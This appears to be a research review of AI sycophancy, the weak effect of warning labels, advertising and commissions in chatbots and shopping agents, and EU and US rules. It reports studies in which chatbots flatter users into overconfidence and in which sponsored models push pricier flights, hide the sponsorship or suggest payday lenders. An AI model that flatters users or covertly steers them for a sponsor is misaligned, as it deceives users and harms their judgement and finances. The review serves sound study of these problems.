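A chatbot can change what people believe even when nobody has told it to. If a woman tells an assistant about a quarrel with her sister and says she thinks she was right, and the assistant mostly gives her reasons to support that view, she may become more certain of it. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users, even when the users are wrong. It probably comes partly from companies training models on people's ratings of replies, because people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

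With no sponsor or hidden aim to disclose, a label can only tell people how the chatbot tends to behave.

### How agreement raises confidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. A number puzzle illustrates their argument. A user sees the sequence 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind it. She thinks two rules are equally likely, a narrow one (even numbers that go up by two) and a broad one (any three even numbers). The broad rule is correct. Suppose one in ten of the sequences it allows also fits the narrow rule.

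She guesses the narrow rule and asks for another example. An honest chatbot picks at random from everything the true rule allows, so nine times out of ten she sees something like 8-2-14 and drops her guess. An agreeable chatbot picks an example that fits what she said, such as 8-10-12. She takes this for a random example, so by Bayes' rule her belief in the narrow rule becomes:

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

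A second example of the same kind raises her confidence to 99%. Both examples are genuine, but she is wrong. The table shows the average belief in the narrow rule after one example, assuming half the users start by guessing each rule.

| Users | Agreeable chatbot | Honest chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Those who guessed the narrow rule | 91% | 9% |
| Those who guessed the broad rule | 9% | 9% |
| Everyone | 50% | 9% |

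With the agreeable chatbot, the average for everyone stays at 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds generally. The group gets no closer to the truth, but a person who keeps getting examples that fit her guess becomes more and more sure of it.

She goes wrong only because she doesn't know how the chatbot picks its examples. If she knew that it always matched her guess, she would learn nothing from 8-10-12 and stay 50% confident. If she thought there was an even chance of this, her confidence would rise to 65%. In theory, a warning should therefore make her less overconfident, but she still wouldn't know the rule because she wouldn't have seen 8-2-14.

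Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated long conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) and reached a similar conclusion. According to PPC Land, neither restricting the simulated chatbot to facts nor warning the simulated users solved the problem.

Batista and Griffiths also gave the puzzle to 557 people, who talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Over three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The true rule was again that all three numbers were even.

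| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Showed sequences that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Showed sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ran the puzzle with no instructions about which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot in the last row did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. The gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences is large, at 23.6 percentage points (interval 13.2 to 34.0). It may be slightly exaggerated, because 16% of the people who saw random sequences left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Those who left may have been the most confused.

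In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise people's thinking but not which sequences to show, and 11.8% of people found the rule. Praise therefore doesn't seem to have done more damage than the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples.

### Where agreement made little difference

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to invest some money. People first said which way they were leaning, then made some of the decisions alone and others after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes.

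The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the person's side. Even so, the gap between people leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. The gap narrowed at least marginally in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened in one. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected it to widen.

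The results probably differ from those of the number puzzle because 38% of what the chatbot said went against the person's choice. An adviser who gives five reasons for a choice and three against is biased, but the three against may be new to the person. On questions with a right answer, people's answers also became more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of their extra confidence was justified.

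Conlon and Schwardmann then told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning. The bias in its arguments doubled to 59 points, and the chats narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by less than before. Even so, the gap was not significantly wider than among people who had no chat.

The researchers suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for it, so only an unusual amount of agreement misleads them. This would fit their finding that the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly. If so, regular users already know what they would learn from a label. But regular users differ from other people in many ways, and most of these decisions involved small sums and didn't affect anyone's pride.

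### Being told you were right

Pride matters more in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how 11 AI models responded to people describing their own behaviour. In 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

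In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did (interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends (interval 0.22 to 0.75). The effects were larger in two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

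These figures compare an agreeing chatbot with one that was willing to disagree, and in the imagined conflicts the comparison reply said the person was wrong. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler, rather than from agreement making them surer. A group that thought about the conflict without any AI would have shown how much. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one instead. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. That test measured blame rather than how right people felt, so it doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that the choice of comparison matters.

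In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The label made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

### Labels that name the sycophancy

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a more specific label would help. In this experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot in an eight-turn chat. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had instructions to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout:

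- The identity label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label said that the chatbot was AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label repeated the sycophancy label and said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the difference from the group with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. An effective label would lower the first figure and raise the second.

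| Label | How right people felt | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of these effects was significant. Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues decided that an improvement of less than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. For willingness to make amends, the intervals rule out a larger improvement from the identity and impact labels, but not from the sycophancy label. For how right people felt, both of the stronger labels could have had an effect of 0.19 or 0.20 standard deviations. The evidence that labels don't reduce the chatbot's influence is therefore stronger for some of these results than for others.

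Everyone in the experiment talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the results can't directly show what share of its effect the warnings removed. The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues allows a rough estimate because it used a similar chatbot and the same questions. Its intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.6 points for how right people felt and 1.9 for making amends. The original effects were therefore about 0.63 and 0.26 standard deviations, respectively.

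On that basis, the two stronger labels removed about 13% or 14% of the effect on how right people felt, and could have removed at most about a third. They almost certainly did less than the political warnings that halved persuasion. The effect on making amends was small to begin with, so the estimate is much less precise. The sycophancy label removed an estimated 23% of it, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds.

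The two stronger labels did change what people thought of the chatbot. Both lowered its perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18, and willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.15. The identity label changed none of these significantly. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people see a sycophantic chatbot and how much it influences them.

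That gap is less certain than it sounds, because the two effects are nearly the same size. The fall in perceived objectivity (0.11) was statistically significant and the fall in how right people felt (0.09) was not. The simpler reading is that a one-line banner had small effects on everything. Its wording may have limited those effects. "It may agree with" you describes chatbots in general, but this one had instructions to take the person's side. An intent disclosure, which would have told people about those instructions, might have had a larger effect.

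Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions. The result for personal conflicts may therefore hold for other subjects too.

### Why the labels did so little

One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues offer is that agreement works by making people feel understood, validated and cared for. People can feel this way even when they accept that a chatbot isn't objective. The labels left these feelings unchanged, with no effect larger than 0.07 standard deviations.

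There is good evidence that feeling understood makes people like sycophantic AI. In the earlier research by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best. A three-week experiment with 1,364 people compared chatbots with friends and family as sources of advice. The sycophantic chatbot fared better in this comparison than the neutral one, and feeling understood accounted for an estimated 59% of the difference. But these results are about whom people turn to, not whether people think they themselves were right.

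Other evidence counts against feelings as the explanation. Cheng and colleagues varied whether replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and this had no significant effect on how people judged the conflict. The sycophantic replies also had more influence on people who thought the source was objective, which is hard to explain if people were responding only to being comforted.

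Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that misinformation is about the outside world, while flattery is about the user. They cite research on human flattery in which a compliment affected people's behaviour even though they recognised it as insincere. Flattery's focus on the user would explain why sycophancy mattered more in quarrels than in Conlon and Schwardmann's decisions, where few people had a self-image to protect. But the studies also differed in how one-sided the chatbot was and what the researchers compared it with, so those differences could explain the contrast instead. A proper test would have people discuss either their own quarrel or a stranger's with the same chatbot and the same label.

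The number puzzle suggests a simpler explanation, that the label doesn't supply what the chatbot leaves out. An earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's perspective significantly less often. If a woman asks a chatbot about a disagreement with her sister, a warning that it may be flattering her doesn't tell her how her sister sees it.

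### A pleasant conversation and a persuasive one

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) found that how a conversation with a chatbot feels can mislead people about its influence on them. The 616 UK participants rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told some versions of the chatbot to hold one of the two positions if they could, but didn't tell any version to persuade.

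Opinions moved towards whichever position the chatbot took, and more so when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. They moved towards that view even when the chatbot had no assigned position. An assistant can therefore shift opinions on a contested subject without a sponsor, an instruction to persuade or, apparently, any instruction about which position to take.

Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic by the researchers' definition, which includes disagreeing so gently that the person's view goes unchallenged. Sycophancy was related to how people experienced the conversation, but not to how much their opinions changed. Frantzi and colleagues take this to mean that people were persuaded by the arguments, while the agreeable manner affected how the conversation felt. But so few conversations were free of sycophancy that a real link to opinion change could have gone undetected.

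*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in text chats. Users rated an assistant designed to be objective as less respectful than an ordinary assistant and two sycophantic ones, but the four did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. Ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust also did not differ significantly between the ordinary assistant and the sycophantic ones, so people may have little sense of what a less agreeable assistant would be like.

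### Whether people notice

Many people don't recognise sycophancy themselves, so they might need a warning. Participants in research by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective (Stanford University, 2026). *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, in which brief chats with agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. PsyPost reports that the researchers describe a "blindness to sycophantic AI".

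In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and half said they noticed no difference. Interviews showed that many of them had noticed one but attributed it to how they had phrased their questions or how well they knew the subject. This mistake is easier to make with sycophancy than with sponsored steering, because a sycophantic chatbot returns to an idea the user already had reasons to believe, while a sponsored one keeps returning to a product the shopper never mentioned.

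Some people do notice the sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes forum users who tested ChatGPT for it, sometimes by posing as a second person. The woman in the example could do the same by starting a new conversation, describing the quarrel as her sister would, and comparing the two replies. Unlike a banner, this would give her the arguments that the first reply left out. But people who post about sycophancy on forums are unusually alert to it, and we can't tell from their posts whether the check changed anyone's mind about who was right.

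## How is advertising entering AI assistants?

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without a sponsor, but some assistants now have sponsors. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to adults in the United States in February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Most of these ads look very different from the sales pitches in the experiments, though one newer format is more similar to them.

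### Ads in ChatGPT

Someone who asks ChatGPT to help her choose a mattress may see a mattress ad below the answer. OpenAI gives the main rules in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company labels every ad, separates it from the answer, and promises that ads don't influence what ChatGPT writes. Only adults on the Free plan and a low-cost plan called Go see ads, and Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. At launch, OpenAI kept ads out of conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics, so the shopping experiments are a better guide to the ads' effects than the political ones.

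OpenAI picks ads based on a user's current conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. Advertisers don't see the chats, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. According to an OpenAI help page, users who turn off personalisation still get ads based on the current chat, and personalised ads were not initially available in Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version that uses only the current question, rough location and device unless the user agrees to more.

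The promise about answers is important because the chatbot's own descriptions were what influenced people in the e-book experiment. Users can't easily check whether the promise is kept, but an outsider could test it by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing how often advertisers' products appear in the answers.

Since February, OpenAI has changed how the ads look and where they appear. In June it replaced the word "Sponsored" with "Ad" and moved the label from the top left of the box to the right, according to SEO-Day's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026). Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI began testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is still working on a reply. A picture in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows grocery ads on screen while the user waits for an image.

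The ad format closest to the experiments is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI announced in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser, explain what matters to her, ask follow-up questions and then follow a link to the advertiser's website. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that this conversation has its own label and is separate from ChatGPT's independent answers and the user's original chat. OpenAI is testing the format with selected US advertisers.

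A Sponsored Agent can answer objections and tailor its arguments to the shopper, as the e-book chatbots did. But the shopper has chosen to talk to a seller and can return to the original chat for a second opinion. The e-book chatbots described the sponsored book and its rivals in the same conversation, so readers had no separate source of advice. Nothing OpenAI has announced shows that Sponsored Agents have instructions like those in the experiments, such as to push a product hard and deny doing so.

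### Google, Microsoft and other companies

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared the main services in May of that year and found that companies had mostly been cautious, and that ads were commonly clearly labelled and visually distinct from the answer. Microsoft separates ads from the reply in its assistant, Copilot. Google shows ads above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some countries inside the summaries. Google's ads come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns, and advertisers can't bid separately for a place in an AI Overview.

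Google had not put ads in its Gemini chatbot app as of January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It may have less reason to hurry, since it already had an advertising business worth $265 billion a year.

Amazon began placing ads in its shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024. In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that xAI would let them pay to appear in suggestions from its chatbot, Grok. This plan would put promotion closer to the answer than OpenAI's rules allow. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. All three companies may have changed their plans or practices since.

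Anthropic has ruled out advertising. In February 2026 it ran a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" (Intelligibberish, *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy*, 2026). In a post called *Claude is a space to think*, the company argued that people often discuss personal matters with Claude, and that advertising would give an assistant a motive besides helping them. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, for example, an assistant funded by ads has a reason to look for something to sell. This argument applies even to ads that are separate from the answer, since a company that earns more when people talk about shopping might train its assistant to encourage such conversations. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the contrast with ChatGPT.

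### Four ways to earn money from recommendations

There are four main arrangements, and the experiments don't all apply to the same one.

- An ad can appear beside the answer, as in ChatGPT. None of the shopping experiments tested this arrangement, so its effect on choices is unclear. An experiment by Qin and colleagues, which *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites, found that an advertising disclosure on a product people were looking for lowered their trust in the AI, because it seemed less neutral.
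- A sponsored product can come first in a list. The search page and the chat placement condition in the e-book experiment worked this way, and the position had at most a small effect on choices.
- The promotion can be in the wording of the answer. This is what the persuasive e-book chatbots did, with a much larger effect, and what the novel-selling and investment chatbots did.
- The company can earn a commission when someone buys. The bank in the investment experiment had an interest of this kind, as did the travel company in a set of tests described below.

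A commission is a way of getting paid, while the other three are places to put a promotion. A company that earns commission could leave its answers alone, reorder a list, or tell its assistant to push the products it earns commission on. The commission gives the company a reason to steer people toward those products, and ad labels won't reveal that reason if the products aren't shown as ads.

The line between advertising and commission is also becoming less clear. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most ChatGPT campaigns now use bids per click or bids aimed at outcomes such as purchases. Advertisers still pay for ads, not recommendations, but OpenAI benefits when an ad leads to a sale.

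Putting ads into the answer itself would be technically easy. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that telling models to work ads into their replies lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%. So a company that rules it out is mostly making a commercial or ethical choice.

### Whether models favour a sponsor

The persuasive e-book chatbots had forceful instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested milder instructions on 23 models acting as booking assistants for a travel company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but left the decision to them. The researchers wrote the customers' messages themselves, so the results show what the models recommend but not what people would buy.

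In the first test, the model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In the second, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored flight in at least some cases, GPT-5.1 in 88% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether the reply had made the sponsorship clear. In the third, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The model had been instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the customer's benefit.

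| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Didn't make the sponsorship clear when raising a sponsored flight | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

A model that rarely favours the sponsor may still fail to disclose sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often of these five models and almost never suggested a payday lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it hardly ever made the sponsorship clear. Wu and colleagues call this concealment. The omission may be unintentional, but the customer is equally uninformed either way.

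The researchers found no false statements about the flights. Most of the newer models also gave the prices, but Qwen 3 Next left them out in 24% of the cases where it raised a sponsored flight. The replies favoured the sponsor in other ways, most of which a rule against false advertising would miss. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more positively than the requested one about 95% of the time, even though the researchers had picked the sponsors at random.

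On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose jobs and circumstances suggested privilege and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. This difference could be reasonable, because an extra few hundred dollars matters less to a rich customer, but she still pays more for a flight that is no better.

To separate the influence of the customer's cost from that of the commission, the researchers varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1% to 20%. They then fitted this model to the recommendations:

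log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's leaning towards the sponsor before it considers the customer's cost or the commission, β is the weight it gives to that cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the commission. Most models leaned fairly strongly towards the sponsor and took the customer's cost into account, but the size of the commission affected them less consistently. Telling a model that a sponsor exists may therefore matter more than telling it how much the sponsor pays. However, models that already recommended the sponsor nearly every time had little room to respond to a higher commission.

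Some models recommended the sponsor's more expensive ticket even when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, doing so 21% of the time on average.

Instructions can reduce the problem, but not reliably. When told to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, though few stopped completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A company that wants its assistant to put customers first therefore has to test whether it does. The models tested are older, and newer ones may behave differently.

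*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with 12 models, including ten freely available ones that weren't in the original experiment. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. GPT-4o recommended it 45% of the time, well below the roughly 71% that the original results imply, possibly because OpenAI had updated the model. The result for payday lenders was worse, with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 naming one or suggesting a payday loan in all 200 conversations.

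Rates like these depend on details of the method. In the first attempt at the replication, the judging model ran out of space before giving its verdict, and the share of sponsored recommendations was measured at about 5%. In another early version, the judge could read the assistant's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, so it marked the assistant as having told the customer about them. Maier and colleagues corrected both errors, but they are a reason to trust the broad pattern more than any single percentage.

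They also found a simple defence. When the customer's message asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the ten models' rate fell from 47% to 1%, and the two OpenAI models' rate fell from 53% to zero. This probably works because the table puts both prices side by side, and the more expensive flight has no visible advantage. A table would help less with novels, which don't differ much in anything it can display, and shoppers have to think of asking for one.

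### When an agent does the buying

AI agents can carry out tasks as well as give advice. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), OpenAI opened them on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month, and they compete with Meta's agent, Muse.

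When a chatbot recommends headphones, a sponsorship label can appear beside the product before the shopper chooses. If she instead asks an agent to find and order a good pair, she may first see the product on a receipt. A label there can't affect the choice, because the agent has already made it.

The agent doesn't have to persuade her either, so even if she were warned, she would have no argument to question. She could read a general warning when she sets the agent up, but may well have forgotten it by the time the agent orders the headphones weeks later.

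When an AI agent makes purchases for its customers, a bias in what it recommends would also become a bias in what they buy. In the replication of the flight test, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700, a difference of about $750 at the midpoints. If an agent booked the sponsored flight half the time, its customers would overpay by an average of $375 a ticket. If a chatbot had only recommended the flight, some of them would have noticed the price and refused.

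How much choice a shopper keeps depends on how much of the purchase the agent completes. If it asks for approval before paying, she can still read a sponsorship label and say no. But she would be judging one product instead of comparing several, and the agent wouldn't need to criticise the alternatives, as the e-book chatbots did, if it never showed them to her. Learning about the sponsorship after the purchase might still help if she can cancel, since some e-book readers gave up their books after the debriefing.

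None of this means that Dots or Muse favour sponsors. OpenAI shows ads only on the Free and Go plans, so subscribers paying $20 a month shouldn't see any in ChatGPT. But an ad-free plan could still involve commissions, and a user would struggle to tell from a list of purchases whether her agent had chosen them for her benefit.

A loyal agent could protect shoppers better than a label does, because it can compare dozens of shops without tiring and turn down a salesperson without awkwardness. Sellers would have a reason to aim their advertising at the agent instead. Researchers have started to study this. *Ads for Agents* (2026), for example, measures the ads that online tools serve to the agents using them. The paper cites related work on whether the wording of a tool's description biases an agent towards choosing it. If it does, a company that has no dealings with the agent's owner or developer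 might steer the owner.

### What companies gain and what they risk

Running AI models is expensive, and most people pay little or nothing to use ChatGPT. OpenAI wants advertising to help cover its AI costs, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By the end of August 2026, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. That is about $1 per user per year, though many of those users were on ad-free plans or in countries where ads had barely started. It is less than half a percent of Google's advertising revenue. OpenAI's ad business therefore has plenty of room to grow, and the company has said it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT.

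*Monetizing Intelligence* analyses how ads affect a company that also sells subscriptions. A more capable free assistant attracts users and makes the ads more valuable, but gives subscribers less reason to pay. Ads may lead people to subscribe to avoid them. As assistants get better, users lose more when an ad interferes with the help they came for. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen sharply, which makes a free service easier to fund, with or without ads.

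The main commercial risk is losing people's trust. The paper cites a survey in which some users said they would be less willing to let an assistant personalise its answers if it carried ads. That could hurt both the assistant and the advertising, since both rely on what people tell the assistant.

OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and in August that those measures remained strong, but it didn't publish figures with either statement. Even if trust has held up, the measures come from people who saw labelled ads beside the answer, so they can't be used to predict how users would react to learning that advertisers could pay to influence the answer itself.

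That risk will deter a company only if enough people are likely to find out. Suppose steering earns a shop an extra $2 per customer, but the shop loses $40 in future profit whenever a customer discovers it and leaves. Steering then pays unless more than one customer in 20 finds out and leaves. Reports of bias in the e-book experiment suggest that concealed steering may have alerted only about one person in 25 who wouldn't have suspected bias anyway, and not all of them would have left.

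Customers who notice by themselves therefore do little to deter a company. A large company has more to fear from an employee, journalist or regulator who publishes its assistant's instructions, because then all its customers find out at once. In the example, the shop would lose more than it had gained if exposure drove away just over 5% of its customers. A small shop that few people investigate faces less of this risk and can build a sales chatbot on the same models.

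## What can companies and regulators do besides warn users?

If few customers notice that an assistant is steering them, companies have little commercial reason to stop. Laws could give them one, but many current rules only require disclosure, often just that the user is talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a label like that barely changed a political chatbot's influence. Other safeguards restrict what an assistant can do, so they can also protect people who ignore a notice or don't understand it.

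### What the law requires now

The table shows which kind of awareness each main EU and US rule relies on. The last column shows whether the rule covers a truthful but one-sided recommendation, such as one that mentions only a sponsored flight's advantages.

| Rule | Status | Awareness it relies on | Reaches truthful but one-sided advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | Identity label | No |
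| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | None | Only if it is manipulative and likely to cause significant harm |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Sponsorship label for paid promotion | Sometimes, if the overall impression or an omission misleads people |
| EU political advertising regulation (2024/900) | In force | Sponsorship label that names the sponsor | No, because it doesn't govern chatbots |
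| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Partly a sponsorship notice | Possibly, through a ban on manipulative interfaces |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | In force | Sponsorship label | Sometimes, if it hides a commercial purpose or misleads overall |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Identity label | No |

Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice should help people decide how much to trust the system, and should reduce deception and "manipulation at scale". It may do this when a voice on the phone could belong to a person, but it can't do much for someone who opened a chatbot knowing it was an AI.

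Under the guidelines, AI agents should also disclose whom they are acting for, so an agent selling headphones would have to say that it represents the shop. The shopper still wouldn't know which pair the shop wants to sell. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

A company that complies with Article 50 can still break other parts of the Act. Article 5 bans AI systems that distort people's decisions through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban doesn't depend on what users know. Buying one disappointing e-book probably wouldn't count as significant harm, but losses from bad pension advice might. It is less clear whether small losses to many customers could add up to significant harm.

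Consumer law doesn't require significant harm. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, even accurate statements can count as misleading if the overall presentation is deceptive and likely to lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Experiments can help with the second condition by measuring how many choices changed. A regulator would still have to show that the presentation was deceptive, which is hard if every caveat about a rival product is true. Zac and Gal argue that traditional doctrine focuses on false claims, omissions and identifiable advertising, whereas chatbots influence people through which products they show and how they describe them. They think consumer law could still deal with such steering, but authorities would have to start using it for that purpose.

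In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a 2015 policy statement that an ad can be deceptive if people don't recognise it as an ad, even when its claims about the product are true. A shop whose chatbot secretly promotes a book could therefore be breaking the law. A clear label would remove much of the legal problem, but labels left most of the persuasion effect in place in the e-book experiment. In September 2025, the FTC also ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. It was mainly concerned about children and teenagers.

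A 2024 EU regulation requires advertisers to label political ads and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to choose who sees an ad, they must also explain how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think this is a better model for chatbots than the identity label, because it tells people who is trying to influence them. They would also have companies disclose the chatbot's aim and instructions. They argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because the companies writing them could be dishonest.

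### The case against repeated reminders

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbot is an AI if users might take it for a person. If the operator knows a user is a child, it must also give them a reminder at least every three hours. A New York law requires regular reminders for adults as well.

In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may not work and could do harm. They say people in relationships with chatbots already know that a chatbot can't feel emotion and become attached anyway, whereas the laws assume that remembering this will make them less attached. Some people confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them or tell the whole school.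 Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder that encourages it could strengthen the attachment.

A lonely person could also feel worse when reminded that the one thing that makes her feel supported isn't a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in the most extreme cases, such reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo draw on related research to argue that reminding users they are talking to an AI can do harm, so nobody knows how common that harm would be. They call for more work on when and how to give reminders, and they accept that reminders can be useful in some settings. A shopper, for example, probably comes to no harm from reading that her assistant is an AI. But the European Commission's guidelines say that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions and for users who may be in distress, and those are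 the cases in which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would worry most about reminders.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A similar existing ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by consumer law, while the new one would apply to every trader with an online interface.

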